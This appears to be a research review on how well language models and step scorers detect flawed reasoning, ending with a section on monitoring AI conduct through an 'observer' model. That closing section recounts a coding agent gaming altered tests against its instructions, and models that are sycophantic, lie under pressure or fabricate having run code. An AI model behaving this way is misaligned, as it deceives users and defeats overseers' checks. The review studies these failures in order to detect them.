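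This evidence is suggestive but imprecise. For closed models, only summaries of the traces were available. When a human and Haiku each judged whether the grader had solved the problem first in 100 traces, they agreed on 73, while random labels in the same proportions would agree on about 51. The "solved first" category also had a built-in bias, because its definition included glossing over the student's steps.

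Some of the excuses are also more reasonable than the classification suggests. One problem says that Jeff has 60 vehicles and twice as many cars as trucks. The circular solution surrounds the answer, 20 trucks, with invented principles. GPT-6-Astra gave it full marks and, according to the annotation, wrongly credited the student with an equation the student never wrote. But the solution describes 20 as the value that, "when doubled to represent cars, completes the set of 60". This is nearly the same equation in words, although the solution never shows how to solve it.

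**Linear probes.** As a model reads, it computes numbers called activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that makes a prediction from them, in this case whether the reasoning is valid. Sun and colleagues trained probes on sound solutions that a model had accepted and flawed solutions that it had rejected. For the open model gpt-oss-20b, the best probe was about 89% accurate on new examples of these two kinds, but below 50% on flawed solutions that the model had accepted.

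Sun and colleagues conclude that a right answer can corrupt the model's internal representation of bad reasoning. A simpler explanation is that the probe may have learned to predict the model's verdict instead of the solution's validity. In the probe's training data, the model had accepted every valid solution and rejected every invalid one. A probe that predicted the verdict would necessarily misclassify invalid solutions that fooled the model.

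A probe whose training included the fooled cases avoids this problem. For gpt-oss-20b, it was still close to chance on those cases overall, but the results differ greatly by flaw:

| Flaw | Detected by gpt-oss-20b | Identified by the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Circular argument | 93.7% | 97.3% |
| Missing premise | 68.2% | 66.4% |
| Missing step | 41.1% | 56.9% |
| Shuffled steps | 22.8% | 84.0% |

When the steps were shuffled, the activations usually contained enough information to identify the flaw, but the model approved the solution anyway. The right answer may have influenced its judgment, or it may have detected the disorder but not treated it as important. When premises were missing, the model seems not to have detected the problem.

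**Replacing the answer.** In the most direct test, the team changed the final answer in flawed solutions that a model had accepted. In one version, they added one to the answer in the text. In another, called causal patching, they left the text alone and replaced the activations at the answer's position with those from the altered text. The table shows how often the model's verdict changed from correct to incorrect.

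| Model | Answer changed in the text | Activations replaced, all layers | Activations replaced, one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 80.5% | 80.5% | 47.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 50.5% | 52.2% | 27.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 69.8% | 55.6% | 14.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 87.3% | 85.6% | 44.1% |

Replacing the activations in all layers flipped 52% to 86% of the verdicts, so many of these approvals depended on the answer being right. But this doesn't show that the right answer hid the original flaw. If the pencil solution ends at $55, it contains a new mistake, and a grader should reject it for that reason alone. In one of the paper's examples, the grader rejected a circular solution after patching because a coefficient in the final answer was wrong, and never objected to the circularity. Researchers could separate the two explanations by counting how many new rejections mention the original flaw, or by deleting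 the answer instead of changing it.

### Is training to blame?

Sun and colleagues suspect that the cause is training that rewards models for right answers, but they did not test this. Their experiments only show what happens while a model grades.

Two papers give the idea some indirect support. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) examined 1,000 solutions by an 8-billion-parameter model and found that 18.2% of the steps in solutions with right answers were wrong. A single reward for the whole solution reinforces these steps as much as the correct ones. In *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025), rewarding the reasoning as well as the answer reduced unsupported jumps to the answer by 71%. But both papers are about how models write solutions, and a model that writes better arguments may still be a lenient grader. A direct test would train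 copies of one model with different rewards and compare how well they grade VAIR.

### Step scorers fail too

Process reward models should have an advantage on VAIR because they are trained to judge steps. Sun and colleagues tested three of them and Jev, a model that grades the solution as a whole. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B accepted 79.3% of sound solutions and detected 93.8% of flawed solutions with wrong answers, but it detected only 67.8% of the flawed solutions in VAIR. That was the best VAIR score of the four models, and the worst was 41.6%. They detected 74% to 91% of circular arguments but only 18% to 49% of missing steps.

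For the two Qwen scorers in the test, answer confirmation can't directly explain most of this, because their scores for earlier steps can't depend on the final answer. On the control solutions with wrong answers, the lowest score so far usually fell below the threshold before the halfway point, so the scorers had usually flagged these solutions before reaching the wrong answer. The kind of flaw probably matters more. Deleting a step may leave every remaining statement true, and a scorer that pays too little attention to what came before will approve each one.

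Sun and colleagues suggest that rollout labels also contribute to the problem, because a solver that can fill a gap in the reasoning will still reach the right answer.

*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence for this explanation. It separates out the flawed ProcessBench solutions that end in a right answer. Models made the mistakes in these solutions naturally, rather than having them planted. In each cell below, the first number is the share of all flawed solutions in which the scorer located the first error, and the second is the same share among only the flawed solutions with a right answer. All three scorers started from the same base model.

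| Training labels | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts (Math-Shepherd data) | 18.9% / 9.6% | 7.4% / 4.3% | 4.0% / 1.2% |
| Human (PRM800K) | 48.0% / 50.0% | 35.7% / 31.7% | 29.8% / 28.2% |
| Rollouts, kept only if a language model agreed | 68.0% / 68.1% | 55.7% / 48.4% | 55.2% / 56.0% |

The scorer trained with human labels located errors about as well whether or not the final answer was right, but the one trained only on rollouts located far fewer when the answer was right. The datasets also differ in size and in who wrote the solutions, so the labels may not be the only cause. Still, this pattern is what one would expect if training on rollout labels makes a scorer overlook errors that don't lead to a wrong answer.

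The same paper found that several older scorers gave their lowest score to the final step in more than 40% of solutions. This step usually contains the answer, so these scorers seem to have learned to judge answers as much as reasoning.

### Giving the checker a trusted answer

In many evaluations, the checker receives a reference answer. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) examined whether having that answer helps the checker assess the reasoning. The team collected 237 solutions to hard physics questions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, without planting any errors. Physicists annotated 174 of them, two language models debated all 237, and the lead author resolved disagreements without knowing which side had proposed which label. Of the 237 solutions, 130 were sound, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 had a right answer but contained an error.

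Eight models then looked for errors in the solutions, with and without being given the right answer. Giving them the answer raised their balanced accuracy (the average of the share of faulty solutions flagged and the share of sound ones passed) from 0.637 to 0.796. The improvement in detecting errors came entirely from faulty solutions with wrong answers, where the share flagged rose by 0.299. For the 24 faulty solutions with right answers, the share flagged changed by −0.083 (95% confidence interval −0.196 to +0.030). The prompt had warned that a right answer does not guarantee sound reasoning.

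A program that only compared final answers would flag 83 of the 107 faulty solutions and pass all 130 sound ones. Its balanced accuracy would be

(83/107 + 1)/2 ≈ 0.888

which is better than the checkers' average, even though the program reads none of the reasoning.

The team then gave seven of the checkers false references: for solutions with wrong answers, they presented the solution's own answer as the correct one. The share of these solutions that the checkers flagged was 0.659 lower than with the true reference and 0.389 lower than with no reference. In 177 cases, a checker without a reference had located the first error exactly. Checkers passed the solution in two of these cases when given the true reference, and in 98 when given the false one.

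This is stronger evidence of answer confirmation bias than the patching experiment on VAIR. The solution stayed the same, so the checker had no new mistake to find, and it withdrew a correct objection.

False references could also make the checker report errors that weren't there. When the team paired sound solutions with a wrong reference, the share of solutions the checker flagged rose by 0.580. In 83% of the new objections, the checker blamed a step in the middle of the solution instead of only noting that the answers differed. So when a checker names a faulty step, that is weak evidence that it found the fault by reading the step.

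False reference answers also misled stronger checkers. Fable 5 flagged 83.3% of the wrong-answer solutions when given no reference answer and 19.2% when given a false one. Yeadon and colleagues acknowledge that it is reasonable to trust an answer described as correct, but such an answer can be wrong even when nobody intends to deceive the checker. Of 99 questions they reviewed closely, 16 had a reference answer that was wrong or made no physical sense.

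Agents that can gather their own evidence may have a similar weakness. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had moved correctly but still marked the run as failed, because a supposed expert had written a note falsely reporting a problem.

The 24 natural cases are limited evidence because only two of the solutions lacked a valid argument for their answer. In the other 22, the solver repaired the error, made it in a side remark, or reached a conclusion that the error did not affect. The annotation rules also did not count an omitted derivation as an error, so the study can't show whether a missing step is a flaw.

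### With no answer to confirm

Partial reasoning has no final answer yet, so a checker can't be misled by a correct one, but it also loses the warning that a wrong one would give. A correct intermediate result can still mislead it. If the pencil solution jumps from 240 to "180 pencils remain", a checker that works out 180 for itself may approve a step that the solver never justified.

Yeadon and colleagues tested their eight checkers on partial solutions, revealing one step at a time and giving no reference answer. Balanced accuracy fell from 0.637 when the checkers saw the whole solution to 0.614, and the share of first errors the checkers located exactly fell from 26.1% to 19.6%.

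The drop may come from checking step by step rather than from the missing answer, because each step gives a model another chance to raise a false alarm. A model with an independent 5% chance of flagging each sound step would reject about 40% of sound ten-step solutions. The weakest checker flagged roughly 82% of the sound solutions, while Fable 5 flagged about 3%.

The effect of cutting a solution short should also depend on the flaw. An invented premise is visible as soon as the solver uses it. Shuffled steps may be easier to detect in a prefix, because one that starts by adding $18 and $36 doesn't show where either number came from, and the checker can't look ahead to find out. Circular arguments could be harder to recognize if the solver has written only the introduction. Missing steps would probably remain hard to detect, since the Qwen scorers overlooked many of them while judging from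 prefixes.

Neither study shows how much a checker would improve if the answer were removed. To find out, researchers could cut VAIR solutions after the flaw but before the answer, cut sound solutions at similar points, and have the same models grade the short and full versions. If the right answer misleads the models, they should detect more flaws in the short versions without rejecting more sound work. The researchers would have to leave out items such as Henry's bike trip, where the gap comes immediately before the answer.

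## Carrying the skill to other subjects and to agents' logs

A checker trained on mathematics may have learned to test whether a step follows from the steps before it, or it may have learned only what mistakes in mathematics tend to look like. More tests on mathematics can't distinguish these two possibilities. A checker with the general ability should also find errors in work unlike anything in its training. The results for Critique-RL suggest that such transfer is hard, since its critic raised a solver's accuracy by about nine points on the training subjects but by only two on TheoremQA.

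### Training on four puzzles and testing on the fifth

Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, ran an early test of transfer with five kinds of puzzle. PaLM 2 Unicorn, a large Google model, wrote step-by-step solutions, and annotators or a program marked the first error, if any, in each. The errors are simple, such as a word dropped from an alphabetical list, and annotators with no special training agreed on them almost perfectly. The dataset, BIG-Bench Mistake, has 2,186 traces, about 78% of which contain an error.

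The team then trained PaLM 2 Otter, a much smaller model, on four of the puzzles and tested it on the fifth. The table shows how often each model identified the first error or correctly reported that there was none.

| Held-out puzzle | Otter, trained on the other four | Unicorn, shown the whole trace | Difference in points | Unicorn, asked about one step at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting words | 22.3% | 11.7% | +10.7 | 16.3% |
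| Tracking swapped objects | 37.7% | 18.0% | +19.7 | 28.0% |
| Logical deduction | 6.0% | 6.7% | −0.7 | 38.0% |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 26.0% | 22.0% | +4.0 | 21.7% |
| Closing brackets | 33.6% | 11.0% | +22.6 | 14.4% |

The paper compares Otter, the small model, with Unicorn reading whole traces, and Otter wins on four of the five puzzles. (For word sorting, the paper reports a gain of 11.66 points, but its two accuracies are 10.66 apart.) This was the worst way to prompt Unicorn on average, with an accuracy of 13.9%, compared with 23.7% when it judged one step at a time and 24.7% when it also reasoned before each verdict. Otter averaged 25.1%, so its lead shrinks from about 11 points to about one. The comparison also leaves out Otter before training, so it can't show how much Otter gained from training on the other four puzzles.

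The one-step-at-a-time results are useful evidence about partial reasoning because the model saw the trace only up to the step in question. GPT-4, the best model in the study, found 52.9% of the right locations this way and 39.8% with whole traces. But accuracy on error-free traces fell considerably, which barely affected the overall score because few traces are error-free.

Tyen and colleagues also simulated error finders with different levels of accuracy and had Unicorn redo its work from the step each one flagged. On most puzzles, the gains on wrong answers exceeded the losses on right ones once the error finder was about 60% to 70% accurate. Otter's accuracy was well below that on every puzzle.

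### Step labels from a theorem prover

In *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained step scorers on formal logic and formal proofs, then tested them on ordinary written reasoning. Their method, FoVer, needs no human labels or rollouts because a program can check each formal step.

Suppose the premises are "if A then B", "if B then C" and "A", and the question is whether C follows. A solver writes:

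1. From "A" and "if A then B", B follows.
2. From "B" and "if A then B", C follows.

For each step, the program Z3 looks for a case in which everything the step cites is true and its conclusion is false. It finds none for step 1, so it labels that step correct. For step 2, it finds one, with B true and C false, so it labels the step wrong. The solver should have cited "if B then C". C does follow from the three premises, so rollouts would probably have given the faulty step a good label.

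A second program, Isabelle, labels steps in formal proofs of answers to grade-school word problems. For the pencil problem, the premises would be the numbers of boxes and pencils and the two prices, and the claim would be that the shop takes in $54. The full training set has 40,000 steps, half of them wrong. The team trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on it to output "correct" or "incorrect" for each step.

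On ProcessBench, average AUROC for individual steps rose from 0.674 to 0.773 for Llama and from 0.759 to 0.858 for Qwen. The gain was about as large on the hardest set as on grade-school problems. This is good evidence that the skill carries over from formal notation to ordinary language and from easy mathematics to hard, but all the problems are still mathematical.

For other subjects, Kamoi and colleagues used best-of-7 selection. They included scorers that other teams had trained on mathematics or, in one case, on mathematics and code. The table shows how often the chosen answer was right. The inference questions ask whether one sentence follows from another, and the puzzles involve schedules, swapped objects and word sorting.

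| Base model | Scorer's training | Inference | Exam questions without mathematics | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | None | 47.8% | 56.8% | 74.0% |
| Llama | Mathematics, rollout labels (Mistral data) | 52.2% | 56.8% | 74.0% |
| Llama | Mathematics, rollout labels (DeepSeek data) | 50.8% | 57.6% | 77.2% |
| Llama | Formal labels | 55.6% | 54.8% | 80.0% |
| Qwen | None | 58.4% | 58.0% | 69.7% |
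| Qwen | Mathematics, human labels | 56.4% | 62.0% | 67.1% |
| Qwen | Mathematics and code, rollout labels | 55.2% | 58.8% | 68.9% |
| Qwen | Mathematics, rollouts plus a model's verdicts | 56.8% | 60.4% | 69.3% |
| Qwen | Formal labels | 58.4% | 60.4% | 70.7% |

Formal labels clearly helped Llama on inference and the puzzles. None of Qwen's gains was statistically significant. A newer model, Qwen 3 4B, gained only 0.7 points on average over five tests, some in mathematics and logic. The paper's claim of generalization across tasks therefore depends mostly on one base model.

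Some of Llama's improvement may come simply from learning to rate steps. An untrained Llama has had little practice at this, and training on rollout labels also raised its inference score by 3 to 4 points. Kamoi and colleagues think scorers transfer well because their output is always "correct" or "incorrect", whatever the subject. That explanation could apply to training on any step labels, formal or not.

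Training on mathematics alone had mixed effects. With Qwen, the scorer trained on human labels picked more right answers to exam questions, a significant gain of four points. But on the schedule puzzles, where the untrained model scored 91.2%, the three scorers from other teams scored 82.0% to 86.4%, or 12 to 23 fewer right choices out of 250. The paper marks significant gains but not significant losses. At least two of these scorers also started from a version of Qwen specialized for mathematics, so their training labels may not be the cause. Still, a scorer that judges mathematical steps accurately evidently won't always choose well on a simple schedule.

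The paper gives one encouraging example of error detection outside mathematics, which best-of-7 selection doesn't measure directly. A witness saw Sarah at the office from 11am to 2pm, and the solver concluded that she could have visited an art show during those hours. Untrained Llama scored this step at 0.94, and the formally trained version scored it at 0.06. In another example, the trained scorer marked down a harmless rounding of 5.444… to 5.44, probably because formal proofs don't allow it.

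*VeriBound* (2026) derives theoretical limits on a formally trained scorer's error on new tasks. These limits depend on how accurate the formal labels are and how much the new tasks differ from the training tasks. The theory might help a team choose training tasks, but the team would still need to test whether a scorer finds errors in a particular subject.

### Subjects that need knowledge

Formal training lowered Llama's score on exam questions by two points. This may be because exam questions, unlike inference questions and schedule puzzles, often don't contain everything needed to check the reasoning.

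FindTheFlaws, the benchmark by Recchia and colleagues, is a good test of whether error detection carries over to other subjects because its five expert-annotated datasets range from medicine to Lojban. Anyone who trains a checker on mathematics could report its results on each dataset separately. Gains that extend to law and Lojban would be much better evidence of a general skill than gains in science and code alone, which might reflect knowledge those subjects share with mathematics.

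The benchmark's two kinds of score are also useful here, because a model that has only become more suspicious will call more flawed solutions flawed but won't get better at describing what the experts found wrong.

### A shared direction inside the model

If error detection is one skill, it may have a common representation inside the model. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* provides some evidence of this. The team took grade-school problems and had each model solve them twice, once normally and once with an arithmetic error inserted into its reasoning. They used pairs in which the final answer was right both times but the written reasoning stayed wrong after the inserted error. They then averaged the model's activations while it wrote each final answer, and took the difference:

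v = (1/n) Σ (h_error − h_normal), summed over n problems

They call the resulting list of numbers the critique vector, v. To steer a model, they add α·v to its activations at one layer. A positive α pushes the activations toward the state that followed inserted errors, and a negative α pushes them away from it. The table shows how steering affected the models' accuracy at locating errors. The first group of columns covers the two olympiad-level sets in ProcessBench.

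| Model | Olympiad sets, unsteered | α = −1 | α = +1 | BIG-Bench Mistake, unsteered | α = −1 | α = +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 73.5% | −5.1 | +1.8 | 54.3% | −3.8 | +3.6 |
| DeepSeek distilled 8B | 45.2% | −3.6 | +4.9 | 25.6% | −5.1 | +7.3 |
| DeepSeek distilled 14B | 65.2% | −1.6 | +2.5 | 53.4% | −1.7 | +1.3 |
| DeepSeek distilled 32B | 67.7% | −2.1 | +3.0 | 54.9% | −2.8 | +2.3 |

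All 16 changes are in the expected direction. This supports the idea that, within mathematics, models use something in common when they recover from an easy arithmetic slip and when they look for a mistake in an olympiad solution. A vector from harder problems had a much stronger effect on the larger models. Subtracting it lowered the 14-billion-parameter model's score on the olympiad sets by 16 points and the 32-billion-parameter model's by 20.

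The individual changes are small, though. As a control, the team steered with the model's representation of the word "wrong". On BIG-Bench Mistake, subtracting this vector raised the 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 3.7 points, more than adding the critique vector did. So a change of two or three points in one model means little, and the consistent pattern across models is better evidence.

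The critique vector may also represent doubt more than error detection. The words closest to it include "wrongly", "Nope", "Wait" and "however". Adding the vector raised accuracy on flawed solutions but sometimes lowered accuracy on sound ones. Most traces in BIG-Bench Mistake contain an error, so a model more inclined to report errors has an advantage there, although it still has to identify the right step.

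Evidence beyond mathematics is even weaker. The paper combines the results for all five tasks in BIG-Bench Mistake, one of which is arithmetic, so the effect could come from arithmetic alone or from all five. Its example of successful steering is a corrected addition. Steering helped only slightly in solving AIME problems, and the paper suggests that errors there reflect missing knowledge, which more self-checking won't supply. The same would apply to medicine. Steering also doesn't train the model, so even if one steering direction worked in every subject, that wouldn't show that training on mathematical errors improves error detection in law.

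### Finding the step that made a run fail

In an agent's log, the checker usually has to find the step that caused a failure. In *StepFinder*, Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to find that step. They ran teams of agents on training tasks and collected the failed runs. A language model then wrote new failed runs of the same tasks, each with a different mistake at a known step. This produced 4,168 labeled runs. They tested the network on the 184 failed runs in Who&When, whose tasks don't appear in the training data.

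StepFinder converts the text of each step, and the identity of the agent that wrote it, into embeddings. The network reads the sequence forward and backward, relates each step to all the others, and gives step t of a T-step run the score

score(t) = ℓ(t) + β·Δ(t) − γ·(t − 1)/(T − 1)

Here ℓ(t) is the learned suspicion, and Δ(t) measures how abruptly the network's representation of the run changes around step t. The last term lowers the scores of later steps, because oddities there often result from an earlier mistake. The table gives the share of runs in which each method identified the decisive error.

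| Method | Algorithm-built teams (126 runs) | Hand-built system (58 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 15.1% | 4.6% |
| GPT-4o, best prompt | 15.6% | 7.5% |
| GPT-4o, best prompt, given the right answer | 20.1% | 6.9% |
| StepFinder | 29.6% | 23.0% |

The network thus learned something about real failures from made-up ones, and it did better than GPT-4o did by reading the log. MASC, which scores each step as it happens, found the decisive error in about 21% of runs in each group, though on a different split of the data. Zhu and colleagues tuned StepFinder's settings separately for the two groups, so the results don't show that one trained checker can handle both.

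StepFinder also has an advantage over a live monitor because it reads the entire log of a run that is known to have failed. Accuracy fell to 25.9% on the algorithm-built teams and 9.2% on the hand-built system in a variant where the part of the network that reads the log in order could only read forward. Even this variant could compare each step with later ones, so a version restricted to the log so far might do worse.

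The position term doesn't depend on what an agent did. Removing it lowered accuracy by about three points in both groups. The term is a reasonable prior for these logs, but it would cause the checker to make errors on a system whose agents usually fail near the end.

### Judges that rely on the wrong clue

*Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) examines how much of a checker's score on such logs can come from clues of this kind. In its first benchmark, Who&When Pro, a program plants each error by adding an instruction to the agent's prompt at one step, then lets the run continue. In the logs of ALFAgent, which plays a text game, the steps after the planted error contain no written reasoning, so the last step with reasoning is the faulty one in 310 of 311 runs.

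The wording also reveals which step is faulty. A simple classifier based on word counts, which reads each step in isolation, picked the faulty step in all 311 runs. GPT-4.1, which reads the whole log, found it in 58.8% of them. In one run, the agent declares a book ready to be placed although an earlier step showed that the book wasn't there. A person would need that earlier step to recognize the error, but the classifier picked the faulty step without it.

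Xu and Gao trained two Qwen models on the ALFAgent labels, twice each, and tested the four resulting judges on runs of other tasks. All four scored between 99.7% and 100%. Xu and Gao then filled in plausible reasoning after the error without changing the error itself.

| Judge | Accuracy on the original logs | Points lost when reasoning continues after the error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 58.8% | 4.2 |
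| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.2% | 9.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on the labels | 99.7% to 100% | 30.9 and 35.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, trained on the labels | 99.7% to 100% | 97.7 and 99.0 |

The same text lowered Qwen3-8B's score by only 4.5 points before training, so the training created most of the weakness. The judges had evidently learned to look for the place where the reasoning stops. Testing them on new tasks didn't expose this, because the logs of those tasks had the same defect.

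This experiment covers one agent and one way of planting errors. The planted text may also state some mistakes so plainly that a reader could spot them without the earlier steps. But the same kind of classifier found 95.2% of the errors in the logs of a second agent, where the reasoning usually continues to the end.

A second benchmark, AFTraj, directly tests partial reasoning. After each new turn, the checker receives the log so far and reports whether a failure has occurred and, if so, at which turn. Only the first failure it reports counts. Of the 163 failed runs, 108 have a planted error, and the agents failed on their own in the other 55.

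| Checker | Planted errors | Natural failures | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-count classifier, current turn only | 65.7% | 20.0% | 50.3% |
| Linear probe on Qwen3-8B, log so far | 77.8% | 30.9% | 62.0% |
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 48.1% | 54.5% | 50.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, prompted | 63.9% | 54.5% | 60.7% |

The first two checkers trained on 1,264 runs of other tasks, while the other two had no training on these logs. The probe has the best overall score but is almost 24 points behind both prompted models on natural failures, so a team that chose its monitor by overall score would pick a worse one for those failures.

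Planting may not explain the whole gap, because all the coding failures are planted and most of the natural ones come from general agent tasks. Among the 68 failures on agent tasks, the probe's accuracy was only 8.5 points higher on planted errors than on natural ones, which could be chance. A larger experiment with 468 failures on agent tasks compared a classifier given a turn's words with one given only features such as the turn's position and length. The words helped with planted errors (64.2% against 44.6%) but not with natural failures (58.1% against 63.1%).

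A third benchmark, Aegis, tests whether a model can identify which agents in a conversation were at fault. F1 scores can obscure many false accusations. Xu and Gao found that blaming every agent gives an F1 of 49.2%, almost the same as GPT-4.1's 50.0%. But GPT-4.1 named exactly the right set of agents in 20.7% of conversations, while blaming every agent did so in only 1.5%.

StepFinder was also trained on artificial failures, but its test runs failed naturally, so the test logs contained no signs of planted errors that could have raised its score. Its accuracy of 23% to 30% may be a more realistic guide to what current training achieves than the near-perfect scores on ALFAgent.

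### The missing experiment

A preliminary literature search found no study that trains a model on masked steps or question judging and then measures error detection in another subject. The search was not exhaustive, so one may exist. The experiment would not be difficult to run. Copies of one base model would train on the same mathematics problems for the same number of tokens, and differ only in the exercise:

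| Exercise | Why include it |
|---|---|
| Fill in hidden steps at marked places | Tests masked-step completion |
| Find and fill gaps at unmarked places, with some solutions intact | Tests whether the model must practice finding the fault |
| Judge complete and incomplete questions | Tests question judging |
| Solve the problems, with answer checking | Controls for extra practice at mathematics |
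| Label steps as right or wrong | Shows how far direct training carries |

A model trained only to fill in blanks has never given a verdict, so it could fail the test because the format is unfamiliar. Every copy of the model, including one with no other training, should therefore get the same brief training on a few hundred labeled mathematical steps. Any remaining differences between the copies would then come from the main exercise.

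The test material should come from outside mathematics and include the four non-arithmetic puzzles in BIG-Bench Mistake, the datasets in FindTheFlaws and natural failures in agents' logs. Researchers would cut each flawed item just after its first error, cut sound items at similar points, and report AUROC, accuracy at locating the exact error, and false alarms for each subject. They should also run a classifier that sees each step on its own. If it does well, the items contain clues like those in ALFAgent's logs, and a model's high score on them is weak evidence that its skill carried over.

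Sample size matters because the effects may be small. Suppose two copies take the same test, and on a share q of the items exactly one of them is right. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d in accuracy at the usual 5% significance level, the test needs roughly

n ≈ 7.85·q/d²

items. With q = 0.2, detecting a five-point difference takes about 630 items. The 184 runs in Who&When could reveal only a difference of about nine points, and the 55 natural failures in AFTraj's official test only one of about 17. For agents' logs, collecting enough natural failures may be harder than the training.

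The most informative comparison would be between the completion model and the model trained on ordinary problem solving. If the completion model finds more errors in law or in agents' logs without raising more false alarms, it has learned a checking skill that transfers. If it only matches the problem-solving model, any gain over the untrained copy is probably due to extra practice. Researchers could also repeat the test with the full solutions. If the completion model's advantage appears only there, it has learned to rely on later steps. The question-judging model might improve only on traces that rely on an invented premise, such as the one where the solver assumes the shop bought 10 boxes. That skill would still be useful, but much narrower than finding errors in general.

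## From finding mistakes to monitoring conduct

Checking legal reasoning, like checking mathematics, involves looking for claims that are false or don't follow. Sycophancy and reward hacking can occur even when every step is valid, so detecting them requires knowing what the user wanted or why the model acted as it did.

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes a coding agent that had to change how Django, a web framework, loads database migrations. Researchers had altered the tests so that no honest fix could pass, and the agent's instructions prohibited modifying them. The agent reasoned that a missing file was "a test fixture, not a test file itself", and created it. The fault is that the new file only serves to satisfy the test and leaves the loader unchanged. The agent's reasoning contains no error like 240 − 60 = 160.

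A reader who knows the task can at least see what this agent did. In another example from the paper, nothing in the transcript looks wrong. A user asks whether someone was wrong not to tip for a pickup order and adds "I think the author is in the wrong", and the assistant replies "Yes". When the user gives no opinion, the same assistant says "No" in 14 of 15 attempts. The evidence of sycophancy is the difference between these answers, which a reader can't see from a single transcript.

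Written reasoning may not reveal the cause either. *OwlSight* (Yan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that models don't always write down everything that influenced their answers. It also gives an example in which a model mentions the user's doubts but then writes "I think I should stick with C". A monitor that flags every mention of the user's opinion would raise a false alarm in this case.

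### An observer with the assistant's weights

Introspective oversight is an attempt to get around missing evidence by using the model itself as the monitor. It adds a third role, the observer, to the usual roles of user and assistant. The observer runs on the same weights as the assistant and has access to the computation behind the assistant's replies. Anyone can question the observer at any point in a conversation, and the assistant never sees the exchange.

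They trained the observer on Qwen3.6-27B in two stages. In the first, it learned to imitate answers written by Claude Haiku 4.5. In about half of the 50,000 examples, the observer has to predict something about the assistant's reply before the assistant gives it, such as the phrase that will begin its answer to an arithmetic problem. In the rest, the assistant has already replied under an instruction, for example to sound like a disappointed museum educator, and the observer has to explain the conduct from the reply without seeing the instruction.

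The second stage used reinforcement learning and let the observer reason before answering. In one task, it chose the option that described what the assistant would do. The wrong options described replies by four other models, so knowing how a typical assistant behaves was not enough. In the other task, it predicted how often a behavior would occur after a change to the user's message. If the behavior occurred in k of 10 sampled replies, the target and reward were

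y = (k + ½)/11

reward = 1 − (p − y)²

where p is the observer's prediction. In one example, the behavior occurred in two of ten replies after the change, so y is about 0.23. A prediction of 0.30 earns 0.995 and a prediction of 0.90 earns about 0.55.

The team then tested the observer on five kinds of misconduct that it had not been trained to detect. For three of these, the team established the labels by sampling the assistant with and without some pressure. The table gives AUROC scores. Nemotron 3 Super is a larger model that the team trained on the same first-stage data. Honesty training teaches the assistant to be truthful in general.

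| Test | What the assistant does | Cases | Observer | Honesty training with a special prompt | Nemotron |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Changes a moral verdict to agree with the user | 1,500 | 0.863 | 0.868 | 0.607 |
| Lying under pressure | Changes its answer when the user states a harmful purpose | 146 | 0.814 | 0.835 | 0.647 |
| Reward hacking | Proposes an action that games the tests | 40 | 0.985 | 0.965 | 0.775 |
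| Fabrication | Claims to be human or to have run code | 400 | 0.984 | 0.984 | 0.562 |
| Value leakage | Shifts an estimate because something irrelevant depends on it | 262 | 0.890 | 0.767 | 0.645 |
| Average | | | 0.907 | 0.884 | 0.647 |

Other methods had lower averages. Honesty training without the special prompt scored 0.864, and GLM-5.3, a much larger outside model that read the transcripts, scored 0.828. Asking the assistant directly scored 0.776.

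All these scores come from the probabilities a model gives to the possible answers without reasoning first. When the observer reasoned and then stated a percentage, it scored 0.719 before reinforcement learning and 0.823 after, about the same as GLM-5.3's 0.822. Reinforcement learning therefore taught the observer to reason more usefully, but the observer still scored higher when it answered immediately.

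The team suspects that a stated percentage is too coarse a score. But GLM-5.3 lost only 0.006 when it switched formats, while the observer lost 0.084, so coarseness can't be the whole explanation unless reasoning helped GLM-5.3 enough to offset it.

### Where the observer's lead comes from

The observer's lead over honesty training with the special prompt comes entirely from value leakage. On the other four tests, the two methods average 0.912 and 0.913. The 262 value-leakage cases are also less varied than they might seem, since they come from only nine estimation questions, such as how many black spots all living giraffes have. The observer has to say whether the assistant's estimates would move up or down if, for example, a high estimate triggered a donation to a bad cause. This task resembles the prediction tasks in the observer's training more than the other tests do.

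The team left the special prompt out of its main comparison because it had not tuned a prompt for the observer. This was reasonable, but the case for a separate observer looks weaker given the results with the prompt.

The reward hacking test set is too small to show which of the two methods is better. The AUROC compares each of the 20 bad cases with each of the 20 good ones, so each case appears in 20 of the 400 pairs. One case can therefore change the score by up to 0.05, which is more than the 0.02 difference between the methods.

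The team also concludes that sharing the assistant's weights helps, because two outside models trained on the same data did much worse. Inkling-Small averaged 0.684 in the main results (at most 0.663 in the detailed results) and Nemotron averaged 0.647. But lack of access to the weights can't explain all of the gap. On the fabrication test, where the false claim is in the transcript, GLM-5.3 scored 0.995 with no special training, while neither trained outside model exceeded 0.63. Something about the training or the answer format evidently stopped these models from using evidence in the transcript. Scores for both models before training would help separate the possible causes.

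Rerunning the assistant without the suspected influence, as the team did to produce its labels, is simpler than any of these methods. An observer could take less compute, and it could help when rerunning is impossible, such as after an action has changed an outside system. However, the question in the sycophancy test already names the influence, since the observer must judge whether the conclusion would change if "the user hadn't shared their own opinion". The test therefore can't show whether the observer would help someone who doesn't yet suspect that the user's opinion affected the assistant. The team scored only fixed-choice answers, so the accuracy of the observer's open-ended explanations is unknown.

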